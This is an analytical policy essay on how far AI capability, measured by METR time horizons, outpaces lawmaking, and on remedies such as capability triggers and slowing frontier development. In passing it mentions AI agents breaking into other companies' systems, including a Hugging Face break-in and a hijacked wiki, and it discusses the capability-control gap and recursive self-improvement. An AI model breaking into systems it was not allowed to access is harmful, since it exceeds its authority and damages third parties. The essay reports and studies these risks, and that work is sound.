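The usual source for $D$ is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and measures their "time horizons". METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve to a model's results to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert about two hours, not that it can work unattended for two hours. The experts are new to each project, so someone who already knew the code would often be faster. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

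METR originally found that the horizon, the length of task a model could handle, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. From the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to the start of the EU's enforcement powers in August 2026 is 41 months. At METR's original rate, the horizon would have doubled 5.9 times in that period, growing 58-fold.

Using a newer doubling time changes the result a great deal. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts it at 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

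| Doubling time | Doublings from GPT-4 to EU enforcement | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (rounded) | 5.9 | 58-fold |
| 196 days (since 2019) | 6.3 | 79-fold |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 9.4 | about 700-fold |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 13.9 | about 15,000-fold |

The 131-day figure is the best choice here because it covers the same years as the lag. The 89-day figure leaves out the first nine months of the lag. Rounding 196 days to seven months lowers the calculated growth from 79-fold to 58-fold, so the number of doublings is safer to quote than the growth.

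Even 9.4 doublings is partly a projection. METR put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and later warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours takes 8.1 doublings, so counting the other 1.3 means assuming that the trend continued.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 20 update, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

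### Has AI progress sped up?

Earlier in November, METR published the results of an 11-week study inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR based this estimate on an index that combines many benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 when other developers' models were included.

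According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI helping with the research and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, as they disclose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Legislators usually see only public models, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is hard to see in those alone and becomes clear only with unreleased ones.

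If progress has sped up by a factor of $k$, governments would have to divide their lag in months by $k$ to keep it at the same number of time-horizon doublings. A 41-month lag would have to fall to 29 months at the 1.4 estimate and 22 months at 1.9. Nothing in the dated cases suggests that legislatures have sped up that much since October 2025. The calculation assumes that a faster rise on METR's index would also shorten the time horizon's doubling time, which is plausible but not certain, because the two are different measures.

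### Testing the second claim

The second claim is about a trend, so one long lag isn't enough to support it. The table compares an older harm with a newer one in each of four places. It uses a doubling time of 196 days through the end of 2022 and 131 days after that, and doesn't adjust for the recent acceleration.

| Place | Sexual deepfakes, from June 2019 | Frontier models, from November 2022 |
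|---|---|---|
| China | 3.5 years, 6.6 doublings | 0.7 years, 1.9 doublings |
| EU | 7.4 years, 17.5 doublings | 3.7 years, 10.2 doublings |
| California | 0.5 years, 1.0 doubling | 3.1 years, 8.5 doublings |
| US federal law | 5.9 years, 13.2 doublings | over 4.0 years, over 11.1 doublings, unfinished |

The lag shrank in China and the EU and grew in California, whether measured in months or in doublings. The EU's lag could not have shrunk in months but grown in doublings, because its wait for frontier rules falls entirely within its wait for a ban on nudify tools and so contains fewer doublings, whatever the doubling rate.

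The United States could soon be the first clear case of a lag that is shrinking in years but growing in doublings. At the old rate of progress, the wait for a federal frontier law will pass the deepfake lag of 13.2 doublings in about September 2027, but will not pass that lag's 5.9 years until October 2028. If Congress enacts an immediately enforceable law between those dates, it will have acted in fewer years than it did on deepfakes, but AI will have advanced further in the meantime. If progress continues at twice the old rate, that period begins in spring 2027.

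So the evidence supports the second claim better as a forecast than as a description of the past. The forecast depends on the doubling time continuing to fall, or at least staying short, while legislatures still take years to act.

### How good is the clock?

METR's doubling time is more reliable than its horizons for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR revised its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

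Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started at 3.5 minutes, so about three of the doublings since its release were unusually easy. As a result, the lag since GPT-4 looks longer when measured in doublings than the difficulty of the progress warrants.

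The most serious criticism is that benchmarks overstate how well AI does real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would mean the clock runs too fast for real work. A constant gap would not affect the clock, because it counts only doublings. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

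### Harms that do not grow with capability

The clock suits some harms much better than others. It works well for the danger of an AI agent breaking into other companies' systems, because METR's tasks include cybersecurity and a longer horizon lets an agent carry out a longer attack. An EU rule on that danger that arrives 10 doublings late has to cover much more capable systems than its drafters knew.

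The doubling clock is close to meaningless for sexual deepfakes. DeepNude already worked in 2019, and the harm to each victim did not grow in proportion to the 17.5 doublings (a factor of about 180,000) before the EU's ban. Better software made the images more convincing and the tools easier to use, but the number of victims depends more on how many people use the tools. A useful clock for this harm would count doublings in visits to nudify sites or in reports from victims. The same problem applies to hiring, where the age limit in iTutorGroup's software would have done the same damage if AI had not improved at all.

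Companion chatbots are somewhere in between. A more capable model may remember more about a lonely teenager and be harder to stop using, but it may also be better at recognizing a crisis and pointing the user to help. The harm probably depends more on how many young people use the chatbots and for how many hours, neither of which METR measures.

The clock can also measure how far AI has advanced since legislators fixed a rule's text, and this use doesn't depend on how fast a harm grows. The EU adopted the AI Act 780 days before it could enforce the duties on general-purpose models, or 6.0 doublings at 131 days each. A threshold for the computing power used in training can go out of date in that time, while a ban on making sexual images of someone without consent should last much longer.

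### Which stages have become shorter

The early stages of the lag, recognition and proposal, have probably shortened for harms that attract publicity. New York signed its companion law within seven months of the first prominent lawsuit, and China's internet regulator published draft rules 132 days after ChatGPT's release. Proposals still take years for harms that get little publicity. Employers had been able to buy hiring software like Unilever's for almost three years before New York City's council had a bill on it, and the EU went six and a half years after DeepNude without proposing to ban such tools.

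Passage has changed less. The table compares the AI Act with three earlier EU laws that also imposed broad duties on companies.

| EU law | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to enforceable duties |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Directive (1995) | about 5 years | 3.0 years |
| MiFID II, on financial markets (2014) | 2.6 years | 3.6 years |
| General Data Protection Regulation (2016) | 4.3 years | 2.1 years |
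| AI Act, general-purpose models (2024) | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| AI Act, hiring systems (2024) | 3.1 years | 3.5 years (scheduled) |

The AI Act passed more quickly than either privacy law but more slowly than MiFID II.

The grace period has not shortened in the EU, and postponement has lengthened it for hiring systems. American states allow less time. California's companion chatbot law applied 80 days after the governor signed it. The state laws probably take effect sooner because they mostly require companies to provide notices, protocols and published plans, while the EU also expects companies to follow technical standards that must first be written.

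First enforcement actions against companies for breaching their duties show no sign of coming sooner. New York City has already gone longer without a known penalty under its hiring law than the SEC took to penalize a broker under its market access rule. Prosecutors have moved faster against individuals, as in the first deepfake conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

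## What the lag implies for capabilities that arrive quickly

Most of the AI harms in the dated cases waited years for an enforceable rule, and AI will probably keep improving during future waits. Many people conclude that legislators should act before a dangerous capability arrives. Their argument has three premises:

1. Capabilities with serious consequences arrive faster than governments can make rules for them.
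2. The harm done in the meantime is large or irreversible.
3. Legislators can write useful rules before they see the harm.

The case for an early rule requires all three conditions to be true of the same harm. Sexual deepfakes did lasting damage while legislatures worked on laws, and AI's hacking skills are improving quickly, but neither fact is enough on its own.

### Whether rules can keep up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in a data center. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, so METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice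 as fast as before is better evidence.

The usual objection is that governments don't need new rules to respond. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart 2025) counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, on top of general powers such as product recalls and consumer protection. Many standards are not binding, however, so the count is a poor measure of protection. The export-control order of June 2026 also showed that a government can take a model off the market in a day. The first premise therefore fails wherever an existing power covers the harm, but it still holds for harms that no authority can act on until a legislature votes, such as those from stand-alone nudify apps in the EU.

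Fast progress doesn't prove that control is failing, either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the gap between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control them as

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

The gap between capabilities and control widens whenever capabilities grow faster. Safeguards may still have an adequate margin when this happens, and a gap of constant size may already be unsafe. Nobody can calculate the gap, because neither capability nor control has an agreed unit. The argument for early rules therefore depends on how much harm the gap allows.

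### How much harm the wait allows

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, told CBS News that worry about AI harming people is "becoming a panic". Others suspect the AI companies' motives. Scientific American reported that an earlier Anthropic call for a pause came days after the company confidentially filed to go public. A financial motive is a reason to look for evidence from outside the companies, though it doesn't make a warning false.

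That evidence is strongest for harms that have already happened. Someone whose fake nude has spread online can't remove every copy, so the second premise doesn't depend on a forecast there. The evidence for disasters is indirect. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can get into other companies' systems, but nobody died. Amodei considers the cybersecurity risk proven and thinks biological risks may follow soon.

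A small chance of catastrophe may be enough to justify early rules. Suppose the chance is 1 percent in each month without a rule. The total chance is then 11 percent over 12 months and 21 percent over 24. The 1 percent is invented, and most of the dispute is about the real number. Someone who thinks the monthly chance is a hundred times smaller would put the 24-month total at 0.24 percent and may reasonably prefer to wait.

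### When harm keeps growing

For a harm that builds up gradually, the cost of a long lag depends on how fast the harm grows. If it doubles every $d$ months, the total over a lag of $L$ months is

$$H(L) \propto 2^{L/d} - 1$$

If harm doubles every 6 months and the first 6 months cause one unit of it, a 24-month lag allows $2^4 - 1 = 15$ units in total and a 12-month lag allows $2^2 - 1 = 3$. Harm over the four half-years is 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, so 12 of the 15 units occur in the second year. Halving the lag from 24 months to 12 therefore divides the total by five. In general, halving a lag of $L$ months divides the total by $2^{L/(2d)} + 1$, where $d$ is the doubling time in months.

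The table compares other patterns, with the harm done in the first half-year as the unit.

| How the harm changes | Total over 24 months | Total over 12 months | Reduction from halving the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3 months | 85 | 5 | 17-fold |
| Doubles every 6 months | 15 | 3 | 5-fold |
| Doubles every 12 months | 7.2 | 2.4 | 3-fold |
| Doubles once, then levels off after the first half-year's growth | 7 | 3 | 2.3-fold |
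| Stays constant | 4 | 2 | 2-fold |
| Halves every 6 months | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.25-fold |

In the fourth row, the first half-year brings one unit of harm and each later half-year brings two. Real harms must level off eventually, because there are only so many victims and people learn to protect themselves. Some hardly grow at all, such as the harm from the fixed age limit in iTutorGroup's hiring software. The model therefore supports urgency mainly for harms that are still spreading, and nobody has counted AI harms well enough to say which row most of them belong in.

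The calculation also assumes that the rule stops all harm on its first day, which few rules do. Suppose instead that legislators can pass a rule after 12 months that stops half the harm, or wait until month 24 for one that stops all of it. If harm doubles every 6 months, waiting allows 15 units of harm. Passing the weak rule first and the complete one on schedule allows 3 + 6 = 9. But if legislators think the weak rule has solved the problem and therefore pass the complete one six months late, the total is 3 + 6 + 8 = 17, more than if they had waited. The early rule would have to stop at least 57 percent of the harm to make up for that delay.

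If the harm is constant, the weak rule is still the better choice despite the delay, with 3.5 units of harm against 4. Fast growth therefore increases the harm from being stuck with a bad rule, as well as the harm from having none.

### Writing rules in advance

The third premise is the hardest to defend, and Amodei himself provides some of the evidence against it. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 there was a high risk that legislation written ahead of time would impose pointless requirements and miss the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding tests. But if legislators in 2024 could not have foreseen what rules they would need in 2026, they may be no better at foreseeing what they will need in 2028. He seems to accept this, since he would leave stricter measures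 for later.

Such mistakes include the Texas election law that covered only video and the EU duties that may not apply to research models. Thresholds based on training computation may miss dangerous models and can also cover ordinary ones. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) warn in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that a threshold meant for only the largest models will soon cover many more.

Legislators can see that a danger will need investigating without knowing what form it will take. They can require incident reports, give an authority access to models and let it stop a release, as the EU did two years before the agent incidents of 2026. The third premise is therefore much stronger for reporting duties and investigative powers than for detailed safety requirements.

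### The option value of waiting

Rinehart's case against early rules uses the idea of a real option, the right but not the obligation to make an investment. A company that hasn't built a factory can wait to see whether customers want the product, but once it builds, it can't get all the money back. Rinehart argues that regulators can similarly act now or wait until they know more, so a new rule has to be worth more than the flexibility they give up by making it.

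A simple inequality shows what this argument depends on. Suppose a rule written now has a probability $q$ of addressing the right problem. If it does, it prevents harm $H$ that would otherwise occur while legislators wait. If it doesn't, it costs society $K$. Acting now is better when

$$qH > (1-q)K$$

If a rule has a one-in-three chance of being right, acting early is justified only when the harm it would prevent, $H$, is more than twice the harm a mistaken rule would cause, $K$. Waiting is therefore wise when the rule would prevent little harm and a mistake would do serious damage.

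Waiting is also wise only if legislators learn something in the meantime. New York City's enforcement department received two complaints about hiring software in two years, and it would have learned little by waiting longer for complaints. Disclosure and incident-reporting rules make waiting more useful, so people who favor waiting have a reason to support them. Rinehart comes close to this view in arguing that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. But detection helps only if it comes early enough for someone to stop the disaster.

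Dickinson and Frazier think $K$ is usually large because even a badly designed law tends to survive once companies adapt to it and some come to benefit from it. They cite California's flammability rule for furniture fabric, which in effect became a national standard and led manufacturers to fill furniture with flame retardants that may be toxic. A poor AI law in one large state could spread the same way. They conclude that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long.

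AI laws have been easier to undo so far. Colorado replaced its 2024 law, the EU postponed its hiring duties, and President Trump revoked his predecessor's order. American courts have also halted some quickly written laws. But Colorado and the EU acted before companies had to comply. Dickinson and Frazier worry most about rules that companies have followed for years, and no AI-specific law is old enough to show whether such rules are harder to undo.

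They would rather rely on the common law, the judge-made rules on matters such as negligence and defective products. Courts can apply these rules to new facts, and lawsuits reveal information that no legislature had in advance. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks similarly prefers product liability to government approval. The EU's strict liability rules start to apply on December 9, 2026, so they can't yet serve as evidence.

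Dickinson and Frazier admit that courts can be slow but consider this a virtue when the alternative is locking in a mistake. For new dangers that could affect all of society, they would also accept narrow, temporary statutes. Waiting for courts is reasonable when a harm stays constant, but much less so when it doubles every few months. *Mobley v. Workday*, the test case on hiring software, is nearly four years old and still undecided.

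### What users lose

Rules may also make users wait for a useful product. The best data come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organization GovAI of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these releases, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7 percent. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

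GovAI's researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially for companies that train models on personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video seemed to face more trouble than text products. Nine cases had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

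The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. The researchers think this is probably because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, some of the delay came from uncertainty, which regulators could reduce without weakening any protection. Uncertainty is also a problem for Rinehart's strategy, because companies face it for as long as a government keeps its options open. He acknowledges this but thinks a bad law would be worse.

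The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delay, so it provides little support for the claim that the Act drives models away. However, the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data and became enforceable only after the data ended. Delays have become less common, and in the first five months of 2026 every publicly released model reached both markets on time.

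These percentages count releases and don't measure how much users lost, so a late image tool counts as much as a late top model. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, although developers there could use it through Anthropic's programming interface from the start. The UK never had to wait for the top model. The causes of delay are also inferred from public sources, and a company may prefer to blame regulators for a product that wasn't ready.

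Other rules seem to have hurt consumers much more than the delay of a few chatbots. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a working paper which estimates that the EU's 2018 data protection law caused about a third of the apps on Google's store to disappear and reduced consumers' benefit from the app market by about a third. These estimates don't count what people gained in privacy.

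### Remedies for each stage

Most proposals for speeding up regulation affect only one or two stages of the lag, and few have been tried on AI. Standing agency powers have the best record. An agency that already has authority can skip the passage stage and sometimes the proposal stage. The SEC's trading halts after the flash crash and Italy's order against ChatGPT each took four months or less. But these examples were selected because they succeeded, and New York City still has no known penalty under its hiring law. Dickinson and Frazier warn that a law creates only "the appearance of oversight" when it requires audits but provides no money for people who can evaluate them.

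A rule with a capability trigger takes effect when a model reaches a set level of ability. Legislators pass the rule in advance, so the time needed to pass it no longer adds to the lag. Under Amodei's plan, the amount of computing power determines which models outside experts must test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that did badly. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove their safeguards before AI crosses each new threshold of intelligence.

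There is no evidence yet on how such triggers work for AI. The closest example in the older cases is the automatic halt in stock trading, which the flash crash did not set off because prices fell just short of the threshold. METR warns that AI capabilities, which are already harder to measure than share prices, are becoming more so.

Review clauses reduce the harm from a mistake, $K$ in the inequality, but don't bring the first rule any sooner. Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, and compulsory reviews of whether a law has worked. They also suggest sunrise clauses, which delay a law until, for example, the agency has the expertise to enforce it. A sunset clause can reopen the gap if legislators don't renew the law in time, and a sunrise clause can extend the grace period indefinitely. EU legislators rejected something similar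 for hiring software and chose fixed dates. Dickinson and Frazier argue for these clauses but don't present results from their use, and they doubt that American legislators will adopt them.

Soft law is quick but doesn't end the lag. Marchant writes for Carnegie Council that he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programs on AI, about two-thirds of which had no public mechanism for making sure they delivered what they promised. The more effective programs had some indirect means of enforcement and a reputation for legitimacy. For example, leading journals publish stem cell research only if the scientists have followed agreed standards. AI companies have less need to publish in journals, and Marchant concedes that guidelines work poorly when following them would reduce profits.

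Governments could also license private regulators. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments set the results they want and require AI companies to buy oversight from private organizations that compete to achieve them. These organizations could update detailed rules without waiting for a legislature. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield discuss four systems that combine public and private oversight. They draw warnings from credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and more hopeful lessons from the certification of medical devices and the regulation of British lawyers. None of the four shows that the approach would work for frontier AI.

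Anthropic's 2026 proposal partly addresses the problem of lenient auditors. Developers would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would limit their choice, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Those duties could shorten the recognition stage, which has often taken years and which most of the other remedies don't address.

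Automated compliance would shorten the grace period. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of the compliance work, such as testing models, watching for incidents and writing reports. They suggest an "automatability trigger", which would bring a rule into effect only once AI could do enough of this work to keep the cost below a set level. This would especially help small companies. They agree on this even though they usually disagree about how much to regulate AI.

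But their proposal relies on a forecast. Compliance staff already report benefits from AI tools, and many vendors advertise them, but nobody has tested a rule with such a trigger. The trigger could also come too late, because an AI system that can test models and investigate security problems on its own may already be capable of the cyberattacks the rule is meant to prevent.

| Remedy | Stage it could shorten | Evidence that it works |
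|---|---|---|
| Standing agency powers | Proposal and passage | Several fast actions, but some agencies rarely use their powers |
| Capability triggers | Passage | Stock-market halts, nothing yet for AI |
| Review clauses | None, but they speed up corrections | Arguments only |
| Soft law | None, because it is not enforceable | Weak, since about two-thirds of 634 programs had no public mechanism for delivery |
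| Licensed private regulators | Proposal, and later updates to the rules | Mixed results in other industries |
| Incident reports and outside evaluators | Recognition | The EU received a report on the hijacked wiki, but outsiders had found the activity |
| Automated compliance | Grace period | Forecasts and early use of AI tools |

### Slowing AI instead

The other way to narrow the gap is to slow AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026, Amodei called for slower improvement so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 30, outlines possible legislation, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both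 infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might take the lead.

Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The model of growing harm gives a rough idea of what such waits could achieve. Suppose a developer produces a new generation of AI models every six months, and harm doubles with each one. A wait can delay a generation by at most the length of the wait, and probably by less, because researchers can keep working with older models.

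| Wait per generation | Longest time between doublings | Harm over a 24-month lag | Lag that would do the same harm without a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 15 | 24 months |
| 14 days | 6.5 months | 13 | 23 months |
| 60 days | 8 months | 9.3 | 20 months |
| 90 days | 9 months | 8 | 19 months |

Under these generous assumptions, a 90-day wait helps about as much as passing the rule five months sooner, but halving the lag would help much more.

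Some critics therefore find the plan far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison is fair, since 14 days in a six-month cycle would slow progress by at most 7 percent. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international agreement.

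The numbers support Lifland on this point. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter. If only American companies waited, and each 90-day wait set them back the full 90 days, the lead would be gone after two to four generations. Amodei also wants cooperation with China and tighter export controls, but neither is certain to hold for that long.

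Sacks makes the opposite complaint, calling the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance and startups can't, as VandeHei and Allen report. The plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers much of his objection. But exempting other companies carries a risk, because safety advocates have long warned about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

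A third group of critics objects to who is setting the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei compares outside evaluators working inside AI companies to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei now agrees that voluntary action isn't enough and wants the law to require the wait.

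A compulsory wait would itself be subject to the lag, because it needs a statute, a definition of a "significantly more capable" model and an authority that can check how companies use their models internally. Companies can act voluntarily much sooner. They signed an accord at the White House 17 days after Amodei's first essay, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement after 11 weeks. Until there is a law, a company that waits can't be sure that its competitors will wait too.

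No one has yet shown that a waiting period reduces harm. The only results come from Anthropic, which says the training delay let it move staff to security work and helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That suggests the company used the time well, but the count doesn't show how many of those issues were serious or how many the staff would have found without the delay.
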